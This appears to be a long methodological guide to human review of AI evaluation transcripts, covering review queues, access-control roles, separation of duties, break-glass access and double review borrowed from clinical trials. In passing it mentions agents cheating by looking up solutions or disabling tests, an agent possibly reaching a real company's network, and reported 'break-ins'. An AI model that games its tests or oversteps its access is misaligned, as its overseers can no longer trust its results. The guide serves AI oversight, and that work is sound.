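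The Erlang C formula, which telephone engineers developed to staff exchanges, estimates the wait. For load *a* and *c* reviewers, where *c* is greater than *a*, first calculate two quantities:

*B* = (*a*ᶜ / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *a*)

*S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)!

The chance that a new item has to wait is *B* / (*S* + *B*). The average wait is that chance times the average review time, divided by (*c* − *a*). With a load of five and six reviewers, *B* is about 130.2 and *S* about 91.4, so 59% of items wait. The average wait is 0.59 × 15 / 1, or about 9 minutes. By Little's law, about three items are waiting on average.

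| Reviews needed | Load | Reviewers | Average wait before each review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per item | 5 | 6 | 9 minutes |
| One per item | 5 | 7 | 2.4 minutes |
| Two for half the items | 7.5 | 6 or 7 | Keeps growing |
| Two for half the items | 7.5 | 8 | 24 minutes |
| Two for half the items | 7.5 | 9 | 5 minutes |

Adding a seventh reviewer cuts the wait by almost three-quarters. Second reviews can catch errors, but requiring them for half the items raises the load to 7.5, which is more than six reviewers can handle. They can complete 24 reviews an hour while 30 arrive, so they are 48 reviews behind after an eight-hour day. A team that decides halfway through a project to double-review more items has to add reviewers at the same time.

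Splitting reviewers by expertise lengthens the wait. If six people work as two separate groups of three, and each group receives half the items, the formula gives an average wait of 21 minutes instead of 9. The total workload is the same, but reviewers in one group can't help the other.

### When a whole evaluation arrives at once

Erlang C assumes that items arrive independently at a steady average rate, but evaluation runs often deliver them in batches. Suppose a run finishes overnight, the scanner goes through it, and 160 items are waiting at nine in the morning. With six reviewers, the average wait is a little over three hours, compared with 9 minutes if the same items had arrived over eight hours at 20 an hour. Adding a seventh reviewer only reduces the wait to about two hours and 40 minutes. Releasing the items gradually would make the queue look shorter, but none of them would be reviewed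 sooner.

The formula also assumes that the standard deviation of review times equals their mean, but the time needed to review a transcript can vary much more. A common correction multiplies the wait by (*v*ₐ + *v*ₛ)/2, where *v*ₐ and *v*ₛ are the squared ratios of standard deviation to mean for the gaps between arrivals and for the review times. If the standard deviation of review times is twice the mean and arrivals are still random, the factor is 2.5, and the wait of 9 minutes becomes 22. For a single large batch, it is simpler to divide the total hours of reading by the number of reviewers.

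A team that can't add reviewers during a surge can send fewer items to human review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, worked out when to do this. They cite a Facebook figure of 60 billion posts a month for about 15,000 reviewers, or four million each. In their model, software immediately decides whether to keep or remove each post, then whether to also send it for human review, and finally which waiting post a reviewer should read next.

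Platforms typically use fixed thresholds and send a post to a person if its predicted harm falls in a middle band. Lykouris and Weng object that this ignores how busy the reviewers are. It also treats two posts with the same predicted harm alike, even if the software is far less certain about one of them. Their rule sends a post of type *k* for review only if

*β* × *r*ₖ × *ℓ*ₖ ≥ *Q*ₖ

For a post of type *k*, *r*ₖ is the expected harm per period of relying on the software's decision, *ℓ*ₖ is the number of periods for which people will go on viewing the post, and *Q*ₖ is the number of posts of that type already waiting. *β* is 1/√(*Kℓ*), where *K* is the number of types and *ℓ* is the longest viewing time of any type. With four types and a longest viewing time of 100 periods, *β* is 0.05. A post that people will view for all 100 periods, with an expected harm of 2 per period, qualifies while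 10 or fewer posts of its type are waiting. If the expected harm is 0.2, it qualifies only while at most one is waiting. When a reviewer becomes free, she gets the oldest post from the type with the largest backlog, adjusted for how quickly people can review that type.

Lykouris and Weng compare policies by their regret, the average extra harm relative to an ideal system that has the same reviewers but no waiting. In their example, one post arrives each period and the reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing one in that time. Sending every post to the reviewer makes the queue grow indefinitely, while sending none leaves all the software's errors in place. Both policies produce regret that grows in proportion to *ℓ*. Under Lykouris and Weng's rule, regret grows with the square root of *ℓ*, so the bound on regret only doubles when posts stay in view four times as long. They also prove that no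 fixed deterministic policy can improve on square-root growth in every case.

The proof assumes that human reviewers are always right, which is a strong assumption because careful people read the same transcript differently. The rule also seems to conflict with the Oversight Board's advice to Meta not to shrink its backlog by raising the threshold for review, since Lykouris and Weng's rule raises the threshold whenever the queue is long. The two are compatible if the team uses the higher threshold for a surge and records when it was in force. If the threshold never comes down, the team has too few reviewers, and the length of the queue no longer shows the shortage.

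An evaluation team should put items that miss the higher bar into the unflagged pool, where the random sample can still pick them up. Lykouris and Weng found a similar need in their model. While the software is still learning which types of post are harmful, it needs human labels even for posts that wouldn't otherwise merit a review. They therefore add a separate queue for such posts, which holds at most one post at a time and which reviewers review first.

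### What current software offers

Several companies sell queues for reviewing "traces", which are records of what a language-model application did. Datadog's *Annotation Queues* and Databricks' *Collect structured human feedback with review queues* describe built-in queues, though Databricks' are still in beta. Langfuse also has built-in queues, but its *Build a human-in-the-loop scoring workflow* is a guide for teams that want to connect their own review tool.

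| | Datadog | Databricks | Langfuse, with a team's own tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The queue's owner assigns items to people or leaves them unassigned | Staff send items to one person's queue or to a shared one | The team's tool decides |
| Several reviewers | Keeps every answer, marks disagreements, and lets queue managers save a final score | Allows several reviewers per queue, with no documented status for disagreement | The team's tool decides; Langfuse checks each score against a fixed set of permitted values |
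| Permissions | Separate settings for who may label items and who may see them | Reviewers need read access to the experiment and assignment to the queue | The team's tool controls what reviewers can do |

Neither the Datadog nor the Databricks manual describes assignments that expire. In Datadog, the owner can restrict an assigned item to its assignee. If the assignee goes on holiday, the item waits until the owner reassigns or labels it. Databricks documents only two statuses, "Needs review" and "Reviewed", so a team that wants second reviews and adjudication has to track them elsewhere.

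Datadog can automatically fill a queue with a sample of up to 5% of the traces that match a filter. This automatic filling applies only to new traces, and it pauses when the queue reaches its limit of 1,000 records. After a large evaluation run, a team should check whether the queue filled up partway through. If it did, the sample may consist mostly of the traces that finished first, such as short runs and quick failures.

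The tools also differ in what happens when someone changes a question during a project. In Databricks, an edit changes the question in every queue that uses it. In Datadog, existing labels stay as they are and reviewers see the new version from then on. In either tool, the team can put the rubric's version number in the question's title or start a new queue.

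## Roles, permissions and separation of duties

A team has to decide who may read a transcript, judge it, hand it to somebody else, copy it or delete it. It also has to decide who may edit a shared question, because one person's edit can change the standard for hundreds of items. Most of the useful rules date from the 1970s to the 1990s, when computer scientists were trying to protect shared computers, payment systems and the files of financial firms.

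### Least privilege and roles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles. One is least privilege, which gives every person and program only the permissions needed for the job. A mistake then does less damage, and if something leaks, there are fewer people to question. Another is to refuse access unless somebody has granted it. This makes errors in permissions easier to catch, because a reviewer will soon complain if she lacks a permission she needs but may never notice one she shouldn't have.

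Saltzer and Schroeder show why permissions are hard to check. To find out whether a user can open a file, you have to check both who is on the file's access list and who can change that list. A user who isn't on the list may be able to add himself, or to change who may add people. In a review team, the system administrator can usually do this.

A team could grant permissions person by person, but it would have to go through the whole list whenever somebody joined, left or changed jobs. Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles and then assigns people to the roles. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, describe it with two lists: *UA*, which pairs users with roles, and *PA*, which pairs permissions with roles. A user who starts a session activates some or all of her roles in *UA*, and her permissions are

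{ *p* : (*p*, *r*) is in *PA* for at least one active role *r* }

Suppose Maria wrote one evaluation and reviews another. If she logs in only as a reviewer, she can't accidentally change a rubric, as she could if she logged in as an author. In the basic model, she chooses which roles to activate, so this protects more against mistakes than against misuse.

Many organisations arrange roles in a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits every permission of the roles below it. This is risky for a review team because a head of department could automatically read, and perhaps change, unfinished findings. Sandhu and colleagues suggest "private" roles, whose permissions senior roles do not inherit. Their example is a group of test engineers who keep incomplete work from their project supervisor.

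A role defines what a person may do but not on which items. Attribute-based rules add facts about the person, the item and the circumstances. For example, a rule might let someone read a transcript only if she is a reviewer, has clearance for its subject, holds a current lease on it and did not write the evaluation. *Understanding Attribute based Access Control*, a survey of its use in health records, describes the approach as effective for fine-grained control. The drawbacks are that nobody can tell what a reviewer can read by looking at a list, because that depends on every item's tags, and that a wrong tag can expose a transcript. A small team can keep this manageable by using roles for actions and a few attributes for items.

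The software should check permissions each time someone opens an item, a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation. If it checks only at login, a reviewer who leaves a project can keep reading its items until she logs out.

### Static and dynamic separation

Least privilege limits each permission, but one person could still collect enough permissions to write a test, judge the results and approve the release. Separation of duties prevents this. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) gives the example of purchase orders: someone who can both create and approve an order can invent one and keep the money. If different people must create and approve the order, they would have to conspire to commit fraud, which is riskier.

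Clark and Wilson's 1987 model of commercial security treats separation of duties as one of the two main defences against fraud and error. In Simon and Zurko's summary, a different person performs each step of a process, and whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. Clark and Wilson also suggested choosing the people at random, so that colluders can't count on working together. With three reviewers there are three possible pairs, so any given pair would share only about a third of the double-reviewed items.

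Simon and Zurko distinguish several versions of the rule, which would affect an evaluation author who also reviews in different ways:

| Version | Rule | Effect on an author who also reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Nobody may hold both roles | She can never review, even other people's evaluations |
| Simple dynamic | A person may hold both roles but not use them at the same time | She can log out as author, log in as reviewer and judge her own evaluation |
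| Object-based | Nobody may act twice on the same item | She can't judge an item she has handled, but a reviewer can't correct her own finding either |
| Operational | The roles a person holds may not cover every step of a task | She can write and judge, but somebody else has to complete the task |
| History-based | A person may perform every step, but not all of them on the same item | She can write one evaluation and review another |

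Simon and Zurko consider static separation too rigid for most organisations, because people often have good reasons to act in both roles. They prefer the history-based version, which requires the software to record who did what to which item. Taken literally, though, this version lets someone perform two of three steps on the same item. A review team should instead list the pairs of roles that nobody may combine within one evaluation. In a similar example from Sandhu and colleagues, someone may be a programmer on one project and a tester on another, but not both on the same project.

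All these rules depend on each person having exactly one account. If two reviewers share a login, the software records their work as one person's, and a reviewer with two logins can submit both the first and second review of the same item.

### Walls between rival laboratories

An outside evaluator may test models for several competing laboratories. A reviewer who has read one laboratory's transcripts may know about weaknesses in an unreleased model that rival laboratories would want to learn about. Financial analysts who advise competing companies have the same problem. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned the financial firms' solution into a formal model in which what a person has already seen limits what she may see next.

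The model groups files by company, and companies into conflict classes, each made up of competitors. File *t* belongs to company *y*ₜ and conflict class *x*ₜ. A person may open it only if, for every file *r* she has already opened,

*x*ₜ ≠ *x*ᵣ or *y*ₜ = *y*ᵣ

Under the Chinese Wall model, a reviewer may open a file only if she has already opened files from the same company, or if she has opened nothing from that company's conflict class (the group of companies that compete with one another). Suppose an evaluator works for three rival laboratories, A, B and C, and for a company that makes medical chatbots and competes with none of them. A new reviewer may start with any of the four. Once she opens a transcript from A, she can't open anything from B or C, but she can still read the medical company's transcripts. Because the model leaves her first choice free, a single item could bar her from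 reviewing the laboratory whose work she knows best. It would be safer for the queue manager to choose the laboratory before she takes her first item.

The walls require more staff. Brewer and Nash prove that a firm with *n* competing clients needs at least *n* people so that each file has someone who can open it. If each laboratory's items need two reviewers and an adjudicator, the evaluator needs at least three people per laboratory, or nine for three laboratories and 15 for five. Absences are also harder to cover, because nobody who has read material from laboratory B or C can replace a sick reviewer for laboratory A. The evaluator therefore needs someone in reserve who has read nothing from any of them. Brewer and Nash use the example of a sick colleague to show that fixed clearances don't work here, because management needs to know what a person has already read as well as what she may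 read.

Information can also cross a wall through shared documents. Suppose a reviewer for A finds that A's model cheats in a new way and adds the method to the rubric that everyone uses. The reviewers for B now know something about A's model. To prevent such leaks, Brewer and Nash forbid anyone to write to a file if they can read another company's undisguised information, which would stop the reviewer from editing the shared rubric. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objects that this rule leaves people able to write to only one file, and proposes building additional walls as information moves. A review team could have one person check each proposed example and remove identifying details before the others see it.

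Brewer and Nash allow everyone to read disguised information, provided nobody can tell which company it came from. They assume this is possible, but it may be difficult with only three laboratories. Anyone who has used a model could recognize it from a stock refusal sentence like B4's.

The software also records only the files that people opened on the system. If a reviewer used to work at laboratory A, the team should record A as already seen before she starts. Reviewers who don't know which model they are judging can't notice a conflict themselves, so the software has to enforce the wall. Restrictions in the original access-control model never expire, so a reviewer who read one transcript from A years ago still can't work on B. The evaluator and its clients could agree on a date after which the information no longer matters.

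### A permission table for ten people

Suppose a ten-person team has two people who write evaluations, three who review, and one in each of the five remaining roles. In the table, "identity" means the model that produced the transcript or, for a flagged conversation, the user's account.

| Action | Evaluation author | Reviewer | Adjudicator | Queue manager | System administrator | Release decision-maker | Auditor |
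|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View raw text | Own evaluation | Leased items | Disputed items | No | No | Cited passages | Sampled items |
| View identity | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge | No | Leased items | Disputed items | No | No | No | No |
| Change the rubric | One drafts, the other approves | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Reassign | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
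| Export | No | No | No | Approves | Carries out | No | No |
| Delete | No | No | No | No | Carries out | No | Approves |
| Read the audit trail | No | No | No | Assignments only | No | No | Yes |

The author can't judge her own evaluation because she has an interest in the test looking sound. She also knows what the agent was supposed to do, which may influence how she reads an ambiguous run. Changes to the rubric need both authors because a new definition can change a result without anyone editing a finding. Neither author applies the rubric, in keeping with Clark and Wilson's rule that whoever certifies a procedure must not carry it out. The adjudicator may ask for a change but can't make one herself, because she could then settle a dispute by redefining the behaviour.

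Reviewers can't see which model produced a transcript, because knowing might sway them, and they can't open the audit trail, because it would show them a colleague's answer. They also can't reassign items, since they could then pass a doubtful transcript to whoever was most likely to agree with them. The queue manager can reassign items, but she works from subject tags and can't read the transcripts. She needs to know which laboratory an item came from to maintain the information barriers. If she could also read the transcripts, she could send the worrying ones to the most lenient reviewer.

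Exporting transcripts requires two people, neither of whom can read the text. This stops a reviewer from downloading transcripts in bulk on her own, although she can still photograph her screen. Deletion also requires two people because it could hide a bad result or a mistake. The auditor must approve deletions, which means she audits a process she takes part in, so someone outside the team should check them.

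The release decision-maker probably has the strongest interest in the outcome, since a finding may delay a launch. He sees the settled findings and the passages they cite. If he disagrees with a finding, he can ask for another review and give his reasons, but he can't judge the item, choose who judges it or change the definition.

The table leaves out the power to assign roles, which could be used to undo everything else in it. In the mainframe systems that Sandhu and colleagues describe, an operator could use every resource but not change permissions, a security officer could change permissions but not use the resources, and an auditor could read the audit trails. In the ten-person team, the administrator could enter each change of role and the queue manager could confirm it, with the software rejecting any change to their own roles. The administrator may still control the machine that stores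 the transcripts, in which case blocking his access in the review tool achieves little unless the team encrypts the text and gives the keys to somebody else.

The decision-maker, the administrator and the auditor should be subject to static separation, which means they hold no other role in the table. The queue manager should not do any judging either. The two authors, three reviewers and adjudicator can swap roles between evaluations, as long as nobody holds two of those roles in the same evaluation.

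The language-model scanner needs its own account. Sandhu and colleagues treat users as human but note that the concept can also cover autonomous agents. The scanner reads every transcript, so it has wider access than any person on the team. Someone who can edit its instructions could have it copy long passages into its explanations, so only people allowed to read all those transcripts should be able to edit the instructions.

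Some commercial tools cannot enforce the permissions in this table. For instance, reviewers in Databricks need read access to the experiment, which is broader than access to leased items.

### A team of three

Three people can't fill seven separate roles, but they can take turns writing and reviewing. Ana writes the first evaluation, and Ben and Chloe review it independently. Ben writes the second, and Ana and Chloe review it. Chloe writes the third. Software draws the items at random and assigns them, so nobody has to manage the queue. If the two reviewers disagree, the author shouldn't decide, even though nobody else is left on the team. The reviewers can discuss the item after recording their findings. If they still disagree, they mark it as unresolved and send it to somebody outside the team.

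Nash and Poland studied a commercial security device that required two groups of officers to approve every transaction. A manager chose one or two people from each group as officers of the day. According to Simon and Zurko, the device kept the manager's role separate from the officers' roles, but its documentation suggested that small companies could let people share roles.

Permission to delete transcripts is too risky to rotate. If all three people can delete them, whoever wrote a bad evaluation can remove the evidence during someone else's turn. The team should copy its transcripts and records each day to storage that none of them can alter, perhaps run by a parent organisation or a university's IT department.

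An outside checker can visit every few months to read the unresolved items, every rubric change and a random sample of closed findings. If she reads 60 closed findings and disagrees with none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the rate at which she would disagree. Someone may rely on a mistaken result before she finds the mistake, so she should check any finding that could affect a release before the team reports it.

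Random pairing offers no protection against collusion in a three-person team, because only one pair of reviewers is possible once the author steps aside.

### Break-glass access

Strict permissions can be dangerous in an emergency. Suppose a scanner finds at 2 a.m. that an agent may have reached a real company's network, and everyone with permission to read the transcript is asleep. Break-glass access lets the administrator on call open it immediately, and someone checks afterwards whether he had good reason.

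Hospitals have long experience with this arrangement, because a doctor may urgently need the record of a patient she has never treated. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules, and in a crisis access to information comes before privacy. But when an exception is easy to use, its use can become routine. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital's patient record system and found that staff used the exception too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. The logs were also too large to audit for misuse.

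*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a study in Norway in which staff had used self-authorisation, another name for break-glass access, to open about half of 100,000 patient records. Some 12,300 people, about 45% of users, had done so. These figures are second-hand and may concern a different system from the one that Røstad and Edsberg studied, but they show the same problem. When nearly half the staff use the emergency route, an auditor can learn almost nothing from its use about who is misbehaving.

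Checking access afterwards also takes a lot of work. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, report that one system at the University of Michigan's hospitals recorded more than 4 million accesses in one week. Hospitals commonly checked the log by hand after a complaint, or monitored access to famous patients' records. Fabbri and LeFevre used software to look for a reason for each access, such as an appointment between the patient and the doctor who opened the record, so that people could concentrate on the accesses it couldn't explain.

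According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection*, a 2026 paper on health data, this method explained over 94% of accesses. If 6% of 4 million weekly accesses remained unexplained, there would be 240,000 to check each week. At one minute each, that would take 4,000 hours, or a hundred people working full time. Even an explained access may be improper, since a doctor who has an appointment with a neighbour may also open the record out of curiosity.

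*Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* describes a 2014 method by Menon and colleagues that compared each person's accesses with those of similar users. The method could pick out unusual behaviour, but it relied on old data from a single site and left out the time of day and the person's affiliation. The paper concludes that early research on misuse detection lacked context and validated measures of success. Comparing colleagues can also miss misuse where exceptions are routine, because if half the department uses emergency "break-the-glass" access every day, someone who uses it out of curiosity looks normal.

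*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes limiting emergency access by issuing a signed digital token for each emergency, which specifies what the user may see and for how long. Sweden's privacy regulator, IMY, says in *Systematic follow-ups of logs* that care providers must check access logs systematically.

An evaluation team should have few emergencies, so unlike a hospital, it can check every one. The administrator's emergency (break-glass) access could cover only the run in question and expire after two hours. It should let him read the transcript and stop the agent, but not judge, export or delete anything. The auditor would ask him about it the next working day. If the team uses emergency access every week, its ordinary permissions are probably wrong. In the example, adding an on-call reviewer would remove much of the need for it. Røstad's thesis similarly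 recommends that hospitals fit access rules to the way care actually proceeds.

### The cost of separation

The hospital evidence supports the objection that people with urgent work will find a way around these rules. Separating duties also reduces the number of people who can do a job. In the earlier queue example, six reviewers could keep up with the work, but if one of them wrote the evaluation and can't judge it, the other five will fall behind.

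The loss of context may matter more. The person who wrote a test is often the one who best understands a strange transcript, such as the one in which GPT-4o crashed CAISI's server by the wrong method. Keeping that person away from the results could make findings less accurate.

Separation of duties can restrict who makes decisions without restricting the flow of information. An evaluation's author can write down the intended solution, answer reviewers' questions and flag a finding she thinks is wrong, with her comments on record, while somebody else decides. Dynamic separation is also less restrictive than static separation because it removes people only from the evaluations in which they have a conflict. Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use among their eight principles for a related reason: people apply protections correctly when doing so is part of their routine. Separation still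 causes delay, and a team that can't add reviewers may have to save the strictest rules for findings that could affect a release.

More seriously, separation of duties may address the wrong problem. Its classic examples concern fraud, where a second person makes the crime harder to hide. An evaluation team is more likely to suffer from unintentional bias than from fraud, and a second person helps only if she doesn't share the bias. If all ten people work for the company that wants to release the model, giving them different permissions doesn't make them independent of it. Their independence also depends on who sets their pay and who can overrule them. An adjudicator who reports to the head of the product launch is less independent than she appears in the permission table.

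Anthropic's review of its own break-ins shows that an organisation can correct its own judgement, since the company withdrew its first, relatively favourable explanation. But it found the fourth incident only while preparing material for an outsider, METR. Readers could better weigh a laboratory's published evaluation result if the report also stated who wrote the test, who judged the transcripts, whom those people answer to and who could have overruled them.

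## Double review and adjudication

An adjudicator can settle a disagreement fairly only if both reviewers judged the same evidence by the same definition and neither knew the other's answer. Clinical trial endpoint committees have a procedure for this.

### How an endpoint committee works

Held (2018), in *When do we need clinical endpoint adjudication in clinical trials?*, describes the adjudication routine from ten years' experience at a Swedish research centre. A charter names the committee and sets its rules. The organisers also have to settle on definitions. Bleeding, for example, has several, and a single trial often reports results under more than one. An endpoint office collects the documents specified for each type of event, such as hospital notes, scans and laboratory reports. It asks the hospital for anything missing and sends the reviewers one complete file.

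Two reviewers then judge the file independently. If they agree on every aspect, the case closes. If they don't, the next step varies between trials, and Held knows of no scientific evidence that favours one method. Under the protocol in *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, the two reviewers discuss the case, and the committee's chair decides if they can't agree. In *Retrospective analysis of arterial occlusive events in the PACE trial*, a third cardiologist votes on a disputed case, and a panel meets if that doesn't produce agreement. Disputed strokes go straight to a panel with the appropriate specialist. The adjudicators decide every death by consensus.

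Some trials use more reviewers when a case is more doubtful. In *The effect of SENATOR*, a protocol for a trial on adverse drug reactions in older patients, the local investigator first grades how likely a drug is to have caused the event. If the grade is "unlikely" or "certain" and a colleague agrees, one committee member checks the case. If the grade is "possible" or "probable", two members judge the case without seeing the grade. No committee member reviews a case from their own hospital.

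In ATTACK, staff redact the file so that the committee can't tell which treatment the patient received. They do this because local assessors who know the treatment often exaggerate its effect, according to *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial’s safety results*.

### The same steps for transcripts

| Clinical step | Equivalent for AI transcripts |
|---|---|
| Charter and definitions | A protocol, dated before anyone reads the results, that fixes the rubric, the number of reviewers per item, what counts as agreement and who settles a dispute |
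| Standard case file | The same task description, excerpt and link to the full transcript for every item |
| Blinding to treatment | No model name, version or developer, and no hint of the result the team expects |
| Two independent judgements | No sight of the other reviewer's answer, or of whether there is one |
| Third reviewer or meeting | An adjudicator who reads both sets of reasons, with a specialist for technical questions |

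The protocol must define what counts as agreement because two reviewers can give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose both mark a transcript as cheating, but one saw the agent look up the solution online and the other saw it disable a test. Software that compares only the yes-or-no answers would close the item. Under the rule Held describes, the reviewers have not agreed on every aspect, and somebody should check whether the agent cheated twice or one reviewer misread the transcript.

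A second reviewer can sometimes infer the first reviewer's answer even when the screen hides it. If the team sends only flagged items for second review, the second reviewer knows the first answer as soon as an item appears. The team can prevent this by sending some unflagged items too.

The adjudicator has a similar problem, since she receives only items that one reviewer flagged and another didn't. She could read the transcript and record a provisional view before opening the reviewers' reasons. The software should hide their names, because she may trust a senior colleague more. It could also add a few items on which the reviewers agreed, so that the team has a chance to catch mistakes both made.

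### Where blinding fails

Blinding matters most when a team compares models. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, show what happens when reviewers make the same errors in both groups. If *φ* is the share of non-events they wrongly count and *θ* the share of real events they miss, then

measured difference = true difference × (1 − *φ* − *θ*)

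If reviewers miss 15% of cheating and wrongly flag 15% of honest runs, a true difference of 20 percentage points between two models shrinks to 14. Equal error rates for both models don't create a difference where none exists, but reviewers who know which model they are reading can. Suppose two models each cheat in 10% of runs, and a reviewer who distrusts one developer misses 10% of its model's cheating but 30% of the other's. Even with no false alarms, she reports cheating rates of 9% and 7%.

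Simulations based on stroke trials suggest that errors favouring one treatment distort a trial's result far more easily than random errors do. Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, report that misclassifying about 2% to 6% of patients in one treatment's favour was enough to change a trial's result. In one simulated trial of 5,000 patients, random errors had to affect 65% of events before they hid a real effect.

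Yet a case file can reveal information meant to be hidden from the committee. *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol*, the plan for a Danish trial of a faster way to rule out heart attacks, keeps its endpoint committee blind to each patient's group but acknowledges that the medical record will reveal the group in most cases.

Transcripts can also reveal which model produced them. A reviewer who has read a few of B4's refusals will recognise the next one, even if software has replaced the model's name. A model may also name itself or its developer, format its answers in a distinctive way, or leave a kind of recorded reasoning that other models don't. Software can replace names, and another model could rewrite the text in a neutral style, but this rewriting might remove a hesitation or an odd phrase that the reviewer needs as evidence.

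It is probably better to leave the transcripts unedited and measure how often reviewers can identify the model. After recording her finding, each reviewer guesses which model produced the transcript. With four models in equal numbers, random guesses would be right 25% of the time. If reviewers are right 70% of the time, the team should report that they could usually identify the model, and check whether their findings differ between the transcripts they identified correctly and the ones they didn't. For some questions, such as whether an agent deleted a file, a reviewer can work from the tool calls and results without reading the model's prose. Even if she recognises the model, the rest of the blinding is still useful because it hides her colleague's answer from her.

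### How much extra reviewers can correct

Suppose three reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of innocent items, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If all three make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10%. Kahan and colleagues tested situations between these extremes by simulating a trial in which assessors misclassified 20% of outcomes. When the assessors' answers were only weakly correlated, going from one assessor to three raised the chance of detecting a real treatment effect from 40% to 56%. When their answers were very strongly correlated, it rose from 39.6% to 39.7%. Adding more than three rarely helped much.

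Reviewers on one team have usually had the same training and read the same excerpts under the same rubric. Their mistakes are therefore likely to be correlated, so adding one reviewer from another background may help more than adding two from the same one. Kahan and colleagues also warn that although group discussion can improve the answer, a group that follows one confident person has in effect a single reviewer.

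They are especially critical of a common way to save money, in which local staff judge every case and the committee sees only suspected events. An event then counts only if both the local assessor and the committee recognise it. With independent errors, the overall rates are

false positives = *φ*₁ × *φ*₂

false negatives = *θ*₁ + *θ*₂ − *θ*₁*θ*₂

where 1 stands for the local assessor and 2 for the committee. If a first reviewer misses 20% of real cases and an adjudicator misses 5%, the two together miss 24%. With false-positive rates of 10% and 5%, they wrongly count only 0.5% of innocent items. Kahan and colleagues see a contradiction in trusting local staff to rule events out but not to rule them in. They would have the local assessor pass on everything except definite non-events. A team that sends only flagged transcripts to its adjudicator should do the same and let reviewers answer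 "can't rule it out".

### Trial results before and after adjudication

Many trials have recorded both the local doctors' findings and the committee's, so researchers can compare the results. Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* combined 47 randomised trials with 275,078 patients. For each trial, the reviewers divided the treatment effect based on local findings by the effect based on the committee's. The average ratio was 1.00 (95% interval 0.97 to 1.04), so on average the committees made no difference to the estimated treatment effect.

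The ratio was also 1.00 in the 35 of those trials where local assessors were blind to treatment. Where local assessors knew the treatment, the ratio was 1.11 in ten trials where the committee judged events those assessors had identified, and 0.76 in two trials where the committee's cases came from elsewhere. Both intervals were wide and included 1, though the difference between the subgroups was statistically significant. Cochrane concluded that committees might matter most where local assessors aren't blind and misclassification is likely.

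In 12 studies of adjudication in stroke trials, Godolphin and colleagues likewise found that no trial would have reached a different result without its committee. Each decision that a committee changed cost about £2,300, and in two of nine trials the total exceeded £100,000. Half of the 12 studies were their own, as they point out. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* reports a similar result from a double-blind cancer trial. Central reviewers disagreed with the hospitals about 8 of 147 patients, and the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the disease progressed in the two groups, moved from 0.39 to 0.40. In cancer trials where local investigators knew which treatment patients received, *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found a slight difference between local and central estimates for disease progression and none for tumour response.

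A committee can also throw out real events. Wandel, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*, reanalysed seven trials with 46,691 patients. Committees confirmed 88% to 99% of the deaths that local doctors had attributed to cardiovascular causes, but only 62% to 88% of the hospital admissions for heart failure. If the rejected admissions had been false alarms, those patients should have done better than the others. They didn't. In the largest heart-failure trial of the seven, 36.7% of patients died after a confirmed admission and 36.4% after a rejected one, compared with 14.2% of patients without a reported admission. (Any hospital stay is a bad sign in these patients, so this doesn't prove that the local doctors were right.)

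In the PARAGON-HF trial, the committee attributed nearly 92% of its rejections to inadequate documents. The trial's result was borderline based on the committee's findings but nominally positive based on the local doctors'. Wandel and colleagues conclude that trials should decide case by case whether to adjudicate. Novartis sponsored all seven trials and employs several of the researchers, and sponsors would save money if regulators accepted fewer committees. Still, the independent Cochrane review is consistent with the team's conclusion.

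The case against routine adjudication is therefore fairly strong for blinded, randomised trials but much weaker for AI evaluations. A trial measures the difference between two groups, and random errors affect both. An evaluation often reports how frequently one model did something, or whether it ever did, with no second group subject to the same errors. In the trials that Wandel and colleagues studied, committees rejected between 12% and 38% of reported heart-failure admissions. These rejections barely changed most of the estimated treatment effects, but they would have greatly changed a reported rate of admissions.

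Subjective questions also produce more disagreement. Godolphin and colleagues report that adjudicators and local doctors agreed on about 90% of strokes, but on only 54% of judgements about whether a treatment had caused a serious adverse event. Many questions about transcripts, such as whether an agent meant to deceive, are similarly subjective.

The rejected admissions in PARAGON-HF also show the danger of treating missing evidence as a negative finding. If a transcript breaks off before a tool returns its result, the reviewer should be able to record that she can't tell.

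### Double reading in mammography and abstract screening

Reviewers who search transcripts for a rare behaviour have more in common with radiologists who screen for breast cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that radiologists in the German programme read hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer. Two radiologists read each examination independently, and a consensus conference may settle the doubtful ones. They still miss many cancers, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% to 72% between 2011 and 2016.

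The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could be used to select which examinations need a second reader. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or reading with AI support. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

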